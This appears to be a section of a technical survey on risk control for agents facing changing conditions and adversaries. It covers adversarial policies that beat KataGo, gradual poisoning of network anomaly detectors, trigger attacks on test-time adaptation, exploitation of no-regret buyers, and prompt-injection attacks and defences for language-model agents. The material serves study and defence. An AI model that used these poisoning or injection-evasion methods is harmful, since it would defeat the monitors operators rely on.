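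The reported early and peak rates are also inconsistent. The early rate is an average over 1,000-step periods, so it should not exceed the peak, which is the rate in the worst such period. Yet the shield has an early rate of 5.1% and a peak of 3.4%, and the version with adjusted rewards has the same problem. The paper must have calculated at least one column differently from its description, so the peak result is hard to rely on.

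The words "early" and "tail" are misleading too, because conditions switched every two steps on average and each early period contained about 500 switches. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that these measures do not isolate recovery from a single change. The agent has also had more training by the tail periods, which may explain part of the lower rate.

The shield has a hard limit on predicted risk that the system can tighten but never loosen beyond its starting value. The experiment did not include a shield with a constant limit, so the results cannot show whether the tightening helped. Driving performance is also not fully reported, and a car that brakes whenever it is uncertain could have few violations without being useful.

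### When to deploy an updated policy

An operator can retrain a copy of an agent and decide when to replace the old version, instead of letting the agent change itself continuously. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) presents a method for planning these updates in advance. An update is harmful if the new policy performs worse on average than the one it replaces. The method looks for the update schedule with the highest expected performance that keeps the expected number of harmful updates within a set limit.

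Waiting helps because improvement accumulates faster than noise. Suppose each round of training improves a policy by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A new version is worse than the old one 16% of the time after one round, 2.3% after four and 0.13% after nine. For long horizons, the best waiting time is approximately

waiting time = 2 × (noise ÷ improvement)² × ln(number of periods ÷ budget)

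With 60 periods, cutting the budget from 0.01 harmful updates to 0.001 makes the waits only about 26% longer.

The researchers tested the method on simulated treatment decisions with 60 possible update times. They allowed an average of one harmful update per 100 runs. When improvement was large compared with noise, the planned schedule achieved 82% of the gain from updating every time, while the best evenly spaced schedule achieved 53%. The planned schedule could put more updates in the first half, when the policy was improving fastest. A simpler method that divided the allowed risk equally among updates came within six percentage points of the planned schedule in every setting.

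These results assume that the population never changes, so they don't cover changing conditions. If conditions shift just after an update, the schedule may keep an obsolete policy in place until the next planned update. The estimated risk of an update would also be wrong, because it comes from training histories in the old conditions. The budget counts harmful updates regardless of how much harm they do, so a slight decline uses as much of it as a disastrous one. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a measure of severity.

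### What regret bounds promise

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents can cope with lasting change. In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Rojas and Lee (2025) argue that the usual risk measures do not suit an agent that never stops learning. A measure with a fixed end date leaves out everything after that date, and pushing the date back indefinitely would require unlimited memory. A nested measure, which calculates today's risk from tomorrow's, must be consistent over time, and they take this to mean that new observations cannot change how the agent ranks its options.

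The objection to nested measures seems too strong. Consistency normally requires only that if one option will look safer than another tomorrow whatever happens, it should also look safer today. An ordinary expected value meets this condition even though it changes with every relevant observation.

The regret bound that Wang and colleagues proved for changing costs and risk levels applies when costs are convex (bowl-shaped). With enough samples, total regret over T steps grows no faster than

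T^(2/3) × (total drift in costs + total drift in the risk level)^(1/3)

apart from constants and logarithms. Total drift adds up every movement, up or down. Lowering the level once from 50% to 25% therefore adds 0.25, but moving between the two 100 times adds 25. Small changes also matter more far out in the tail. The paper's limit on how much CVaR can change is 45 times as large for a move from 10% to 5% as for one from 50% to 45%. To get the stated bound, the designer has to set the learning rate using the total drift, which nobody knows in advance.

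If the total drift is 1 and T is 1,000, the bound is 100, again ignoring constants. The bound doesn't distinguish between an extra loss of 0.1 at every step and an extra loss of 1 at each of the first 100 steps after a change with none afterwards, because both add up to 100.

Maity, Modak and Toso (2026), in *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes*, prove a similar result for an agent that is deployed repeatedly. At most a small fraction ε of the environment's rewards and transition probabilities changes from one deployment to the next. To estimate each reward or probability, the agent starts with data from the newest deployment, adds data from progressively older ones, and stops when the estimates no longer agree. If recent data put a reward between 4 and 8, and older data put it between 9 and 11, the agent uses only the recent data.

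If the agent makes H observations per deployment and ε is small enough, its average shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to √(ε ÷ H), ignoring logarithmic factors. This average includes decisions made before the agent has seen any new data. But the agent must know when each deployment begins, and it can still lose a lot in the one deployment where a crucial quantity has changed, even if its average shortfall is small.

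### Controlling CVaR against an opponent

Conformal methods choose a threshold from past results so that a stated limit on risk holds without assuming a shape for the distribution. The CVaR guarantee in *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) still requires exchangeable losses, meaning that every order of the losses is equally likely. A regime change breaks that condition because losses from the new regime all come at the end.

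Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, remove the condition by updating the threshold after every result. One of their experiments filters toxic text from a language model. A program scores possible responses and blocks those above a threshold. To control the worst 15% of results, the update is

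penalty = c + (toxicity above c) ÷ 0.15

new threshold = old threshold − 0.05 × (penalty − target)

The number c is a running estimate of where the worst 15% begins. Suppose c is 0.05 and the target is 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. A harmless response raises the threshold by 0.0025, while one with a toxicity of 0.7 lowers it by 0.21. Undoing that decrease takes about 86 harmless responses, so this rule also tightens much faster than it loosens.

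CVaR over the whole sequence provably stays below the target plus a term that shrinks inversely with the square root of the sequence's length, even if an opponent chooses every loss after seeing the threshold. The guarantee assumes that the controller can always switch to a setting with the lowest possible loss. A chatbot can do this by refusing to answer, but LTCM could not do it when buyers had left its markets.

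The proven limit on CVaR is also loose. With the experiment's settings and a starting threshold of 0.5, the limit is about 0.26 after 10,000 responses, compared with a target of 0.1. Bringing it within 0.01 of the target would take more than two million responses.

In practice the method did much better than its guarantee. CVaR stayed close to the target even when the researchers made the available responses steadily more toxic or changed them abruptly. A fixed threshold, chosen from the first 1,000 samples, kept CVaR well below the target throughout, so it was safe but blocked more text than necessary. Updating the threshold in this test therefore improved usefulness rather than safety.

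In the second experiment, the controller divided money between US stocks and government bonds from 1991 to 2025. The target was an average loss of 1% on the worst 15% of days. This average (the CVaR), measured over the latest 180 days, stayed near the target for most of the period but rose modestly in the dot-com crash, the 2008 crisis and the turbulence after 2020. The controller made its largest cuts in stocks around the 2008 crisis and the turbulence after 2020. It responds to losses after they happen, so it cannot protect the investor from the first ones.

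### Heavy losses just after a change

A guarantee about a long-run average puts almost no limit on the losses just after conditions change. The target in the stock and bond experiment allows an average loss of 1% on the worst 15% of days. Over 10,000 trading days, that is 1,500 days whose losses may total 1,500 percentage points. An account could lose 15% a day for 100 days in a row, lose nothing on any other day, and still meet the target exactly. It would have lost about 80% of its money after the first ten of those days. Chen and colleagues' controller would normally cut its holdings long before the hundredth day, but how much it lost before doing so would depend on its step size and on how much stock it held when conditions changed.

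Long averages suit an agent that makes many small, separate decisions and can survive any one of them. They work poorly for a leveraged fund, whose lenders may close it down in the first week, and for a robot, which can't benefit from later caution if it breaks in its first fall. A cap based on the largest plausible jump, like the one calculated for the Swiss franc, limits losses from the first day.

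## Opponents who exploit fixed policies and opponents who exploit learning ones

An opponent studies the agent and creates the conditions in which it fails, whereas most of the regime changes described so far had nothing to do with any particular agent. If the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) is fixed, the opponent can practise against a copy, find a weakness and use it repeatedly. The thief who borrowed against stolen rsETH needed only a fixed limit to exploit. Learning may remove the weakness, but it also lets an opponent poison the data the agent learns from, much as a small, persistent signal can destabilise an adaptive controller.

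### Best responses to a fixed strategy

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors for one point a round, choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of the rounds and loses 25%, gaining 0.25 points a round on average. Always playing paper is the best response to this agent. An agent's exploitability is how much more a best response earns against it than against perfect play, which here is 0.25 points a round. An agent that plays each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

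Nobody can calculate a best response in a game as large as Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Researchers instead train an opponent against the agent and use its win rate as a minimum estimate of how exploitable the agent is. Go programs seemed likely to do well in this test because they learn by playing against themselves, and idealised versions of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

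### A weak player that beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves, and the program then searches ahead. It gets stronger as it searches more positions per move, and at 4,096 positions it is already much stronger than the best human players.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. The adversary started by playing random moves against old, weak versions of KataGo and faced stronger versions as it improved.

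Training the first adversary took only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million, which takes more than an hour per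 move on good home hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

Amateurs can beat this adversary. It wins by exploiting one blind spot, so its record is weak evidence of its general strength. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a win for a human professional.

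Keeping a policy secret gives only partial protection against such attacks. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A player of its strength should win almost no games against them. People who understood the attack could adapt it to beat several such programs.

### New opponents for each defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the old adversary lost all 50 test games against a new version that searched only 32 positions per move. But after more training, the adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move.

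In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the second, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network design had caused the weakness. The table shows how newly trained opponents did. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

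| Program under attack | Opponent's method | Win rate (positions searched per move by the program) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 97% (4,096), 72% (10 million) |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 47% (4,096), 17.5% (100,000) |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | Ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift", a trick involving a rule against repeating positions | 91% (512) |
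| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 42% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, by a separately trained opponent | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| New program with a vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 78% (65,536) |

The defences can't be ranked by these rates, because some opponents trained longer than others. But each defence worked against the attacks it had seen and failed against new ones, most of which were variations on the ring. The nine-round defence made attacks harder when KataGo searched deeply. When KataGo searched 512 positions per move, the separately trained opponent won 81% of games with less than 5% of the defended program's computing. At 4,096 positions it won only 4%, and further training could not raise that rate.

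KataGo could not learn to avoid the ring attack, although even beginners can. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that rings come in an enormous number of variations, differing in size, in the stones inside them and in the groups around them. They seldom occur in self-play, and what KataGo learns about ordinary groups does not carry over well enough. An adversary needs to find only one variation that KataGo misjudges. Rare actions cause a similar problem in offline learning, but here an opponent deliberately steers the agent towards situations that are missing from its data.

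Attackers have had similar success in other games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added adversarial agents to games with several parties, including the video game StarCraft II. Retraining the victims against these agents was not an adequate defence on its own, and robustness collapsed when the attackers retrained and changed in number. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of a player's available actions in poker and other games. The victims did not recover even with longer training, so continued learning does not guarantee that an agent will overcome an attack.

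### KataGo against people in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Shin started with two extra stones and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Shin played the deciding game conventionally, avoiding complicated fights and securing territory.

In ordinary play, the best human needs a handicap of about two stones to compete with KataGo, while a weaker player who knows the ring attack has won after giving KataGo nine stones. The comparison is rough because the versions and time limits differed. But an agent's results against ordinary opponents are a poor guide to how it will do against one who has studied its weaknesses.

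According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the former world champion Ke Jie, who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. His remarks agree with the earlier experiments, though they are not match results.

### Shifting a detector a little at a time

An agent with a fixed policy keeps losing to the same trick, so letting it learn from experience seems sensible. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied what can go wrong with a detector of attacks on a computer network. The detector used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to learn the main patterns in recent traffic, and it raised an alarm when new traffic did not fit them. It had to retrain regularly because normal traffic changes.

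An opponent planning an attack can first add harmless-looking traffic, so that the retrained detector treats traffic resembling the attack as normal. Moderate amounts of this added traffic made evasion much more likely. The opponent can also make the poisoning harder to notice by spreading it over several retraining periods, starting small and adding more each time.

A much simpler detector shows why gradual change works. Suppose normal traffic is 100 units and the detector raises an alarm when traffic is more than 20% above the previous week's level. A sudden rise to 200 sets off the alarm. If traffic instead rises by 20% a week, it passes 200 by the fourth week without an alarm, because the detector compares each week only with the one before.

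Rubinstein and colleagues greatly reduced the effect of poisoning by replacing the detector's method with one from robust statistics, which limits how much extreme observations can affect the result. Some systems are also naturally harder to poison. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) examined neural networks that monitor industrial equipment and retrain while running, and found them more resistant than detectors in other fields. A plausible reason is that sensor readings from physical equipment have to stay consistent with one another and with the laws of physics.

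### Attacks on models that adapt to each batch

Some image classifiers adapt much faster. In test-time adaptation, a model processes images in batches and adjusts itself to each batch before classifying it. This helps when conditions such as fog make all the images look different from the training data. But each image can then affect how the model classifies the others in its batch.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. With malicious images making up 5% of a batch, they could make the model give a target image they had not altered a wrong label of their choice more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, a standard set of photographs with added blur, snow and other distortions.

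Much of the weakness comes from a step called batch normalisation, which rescales each of the model's internal measurements, or features:

normalised value = (value − average) ÷ standard deviation

An ordinary model normalises each feature using the average and standard deviation from its training data, while an adapting model uses those of the current batch. Suppose a feature normally has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model applies a label if the normalised value is above 0.5. An image with a value of 1 gets the label. If five of the 100 images in a batch are malicious and have a value of 6, the batch average rises to 0.3 and the standard deviation to 1.63. The adapting model then normalises the unaltered image's value of 1 to (1 − 0.3) ÷ 1.63 = 0.43, so the image loses its label.

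One defence that Wu and colleagues tested blends the batch statistics with those from training. With an equal blend, the average in the example is 0.15 and the standard deviation about 1.35, so the image scores 0.63 and keeps its label. But the blend weakens adaptation to real changes. If fog adds 2 to the feature in every image, the blend removes only half of the effect, while full adaptation would remove all of it. With the blend, an image that should score 0 scores 1 and gets a label it should not have.

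The attack assumed a powerful opponent, such as an insider, who knew the model's current parameters and could see the other images in the batch. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) considers it unrealistic to assume knowledge of the parameters, because they keep changing, and develops attacks that do not need them. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) presents an attack that is harder to notice, because the adapted model misclassifies only inputs that carry a particular trigger and otherwise behaves almost normally. The paper regards earlier attacks as easy to spot, though Wu and colleagues had already tried a version that preserved accuracy on the remaining images. An operator who checks only overall accuracy could miss either the trigger attack or Wu and colleagues' version.

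### Selling to a buyer that tracks averages

Poisoning relies on misleading data, but *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows that an opponent can profit from a learning agent even if everything the agent observes is real. In the paper's model, a seller offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it varies randomly. The seller sets the rules and prices, and the buyer chooses its bids with a learning algorithm.

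Their main result concerns mean-based algorithms, which nearly always choose the option with the best average record so far. Over T rounds, such an algorithm satisfies this condition:

if (total reward of option A so far) < (total reward of option B so far) − γT, it chooses A with probability at most γ

Here γ is a small number that shrinks towards zero as T grows. Many common algorithms are mean-based, including standard versions of EXP3 and multiplicative weights. They are also "no-regret" algorithms, which means that their average regret per round shrinks to zero. Regret here is the difference between the buyer's total and the total from using the best fixed bid for each value throughout.

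Suppose the item is worth $1 to the buyer in half the rounds, $2 in a quarter and $4 in a quarter, for an average of $2. A seller who charges the same price in every round can earn at most $1 a round on average, for example by charging $1 and always selling. Now suppose the seller gives the item away for 600 rounds, then charges $4 for 600 rounds. The buyer keeps a separate record for each value and buys as long as buying has a better total than not buying.

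| Value of the item to the buyer | Gain per free round | Loss per round at $4 | Stops buying after round | Average payment per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $3 | 800 | $0.67 |
| $2 | $2 | $2 | 1,200 | $2.00 |
| $4 | $4 | $0 | 1,200 | $2.00 |

The seller earns $1.33 a round, a third more than with any fixed price. The buyer gained so much from buying in the free rounds that it keeps paying more than the item is worth until its losses cancel those gains. Yet it has no regret. When the item is worth $1 or $2, the buyer ends up with about zero, the same as if it had never bought and no worse than if it had always bought.

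In this simple scheme, the buyer still keeps an average of $2 a round when the item is worth $4. Braverman and colleagues' full auction offers several bid levels that turn from free to expensive at different times. As the record of one level worsens, the buyer moves to another, and over enough rounds the seller collects almost the full value of the item, $2 a round in this example. The same auction works for any distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers and shows that the seller can collect nearly the highest value among them in each round.

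A limit on bids helps but isn't a complete defence. If the buyer never pays more than the item is worth that day, the seller's scheme earns only $0.50 a round, less than a fixed price would. Braverman and colleagues show that the seller can still earn more than a fixed price would in some cases, by setting a high minimum bid and lowering it over time. Only high bids win while the minimum is high, so high bids build up the best record, and the buyer keeps bidding high after the minimum has dropped.

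Some learners cannot be exploited in this way. In the example, when its value was $2, the buyer would have done better by acting as it did at a value of $1 and stopping after round 800. Over 1,200 rounds at a value of $2, it would have gained $1,200 and lost $400, instead of finishing with nothing. Braverman and colleagues adapt EXP3 to make such comparisons, so that the buyer has no regret relative to acting as if its value were lower. Against this buyer, the seller can do no better than charge the best fixed price throughout.

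Forgetting old data sooner would not solve the problem. A buyer with a short memory would stop overpaying earlier, but the seller could also lure it back sooner with another free period.

These theorems are about a seller who controls the rules and a buyer who never considers why prices are changing. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most advertisers on the search engine Bing bid in ways largely consistent with no-regret learning. That evidence makes the model relevant to real auctions, but it does not show that those advertisers use mean-based algorithms or that anyone exploits them this way.

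### The cost of a changing risk attitude

An agent can also lose money to an opponent when its data are accurate and its risk estimate is right. Suppose a long-term contract covers an agent against a certain kind of loss. The risk never changes, and the contract is always worth 8 in expected payouts. After a shock, the agent becomes more cautious and buys the cover for 12. After a calm spell it becomes bolder and sells the same cover for 5. It loses 7 and is back where it started, without cover, ready to pay 12 after the next shock. Ten such cycles cost it 70. (The agent did have protection during the calm spell, but if the spell is short compared with the contract, that protection was worth little.)

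An opponent who takes the other side of both trades earns 7 a cycle without forecasting shocks or falsifying data. If frightening news stories are enough to make the agent cautious, the opponent may be able to speed up the cycle by spreading some. Each trade looks reasonable on its own, because people often pay more than the expected payout for insurance and some people like to gamble. The loss shows up only when somebody compares the price the agent paid with the price it later accepted.

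Now suppose that losses really do cluster after a shock. The contract stays in force after each payout, and right after a shock it is worth 12, because expected payouts are 7 during the dangerous period and 5 afterwards. The agent again buys for 12 and sells for 5, but this time it receives an average of 7 in between, so neither side gains on average. To profit, the opponent would have to mislead the agent about the danger.

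The agent's own trades may not show which situation it is in. An average payout of 7 could mean a 7% chance of receiving 100. Even if that estimate is right, the agent would go ten cycles without a payout about 48% of the time and appear to have lost 70 for nothing. Justifying a price of 12 therefore requires wider evidence, such as long records of whether losses follow shocks.

An investor who wants less risk after losing half her savings may sell once at a poor price, but an opponent can profit repeatedly only if she keeps reversing her decision. A rule that infers her attitude to risk from recent market moves would cause such reversals. The agent's owner can limit the losses by setting a price range. If the agent may never pay more than 10 for insurance cover or sell it for less than 7, it loses at most 3 each time it buys and resells the cover.

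### What the remedies cost

The next table compares several remedies using the simple traffic detector. For each remedy, it shows how long a patient opponent needs to double the traffic without any risk of an alarm, and how long false alarms last after legitimate traffic jumps by 60% and stays there.

| Detector | Time to double traffic unnoticed | False alarms after an honest 60% jump |
|---|---|---|
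| Compares traffic with last week's and allows a rise of 20% | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| Same, but picks the allowed rise at random between 5% and 35% each week | 15 weeks | 1 week |
| Allows 20% above a baseline that can move by at most 2% a week | 27 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Allows 20% above the average of last week's traffic and a verified normal week's | Never, since traffic cannot rise by more than 50% | Until somebody verifies a new normal week |

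Randomising works because the opponent cannot aim just below a known threshold. An opponent who raises traffic by 20% a week has only a 6% chance of getting through four weeks without an alarm. But a harmless 10% rise now sets off an alarm one time in six. In a game, randomising also means winning less against weak opponents. A rock-paper-scissors player who randomises to be unexploitable breaks even against someone who always plays rock, while a player who had learned to answer with paper would win every round. Calculating a perfectly balanced strategy for Go is infeasible, but Tseng and colleagues point to methods that train a population of strategies or approximate balanced play. One of these methods has worked in the board game Stratego, which is even larger than Go.

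An update limit slows a patient opponent but does not stop them, and it slows adaptation to real changes just as much. It gives people time to notice the drift, which helps only if someone is monitoring for it. Trusted data can stop the drift altogether, but they go out of date, and someone has to pay to verify new data. If the opponent has already influenced the week of data marked as verified, the detector will measure drift from the wrong baseline.

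The usual way to protect a fixed policy is to train it against attackers before deployment. Most of the computing goes into finding the attacks. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of training, the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as the defender. They suggest defences that update the policy while opponents are still looking for weaknesses. That would turn a fixed policy into a learning one, so its designers would also have to protect it against poisoning.

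Developers now use similar methods to protect language-model agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacking model and a defending model together. The defenders improved almost steadily on tests kept out of training, and were more robust in the end than defenders trained against attackers that did not learn. Successful attacks did not always work on other models, because the attacker had learned to tailor them to its current opponent. A defence trained against one attacker may therefore miss attacks that another would find.

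*AutoDojo* (2026) gives less reason for optimism about defences that try to recognise malicious text. Its attacking program rewords an injection until it gets past the defence in place. If developers retrain the detector on those attacks, the program starts again against the new version. The most robust defences in its tests, CaMeL and ROPE, instead restrict where the agent may get the information it uses in an action, such as the account number for a payment. This applies the idea of trusted data to individual actions, and it has a similar drawback. An agent that may take account numbers only from its owner's records cannot pay a new supplier's emailed invoice until the owner has added the supplier.
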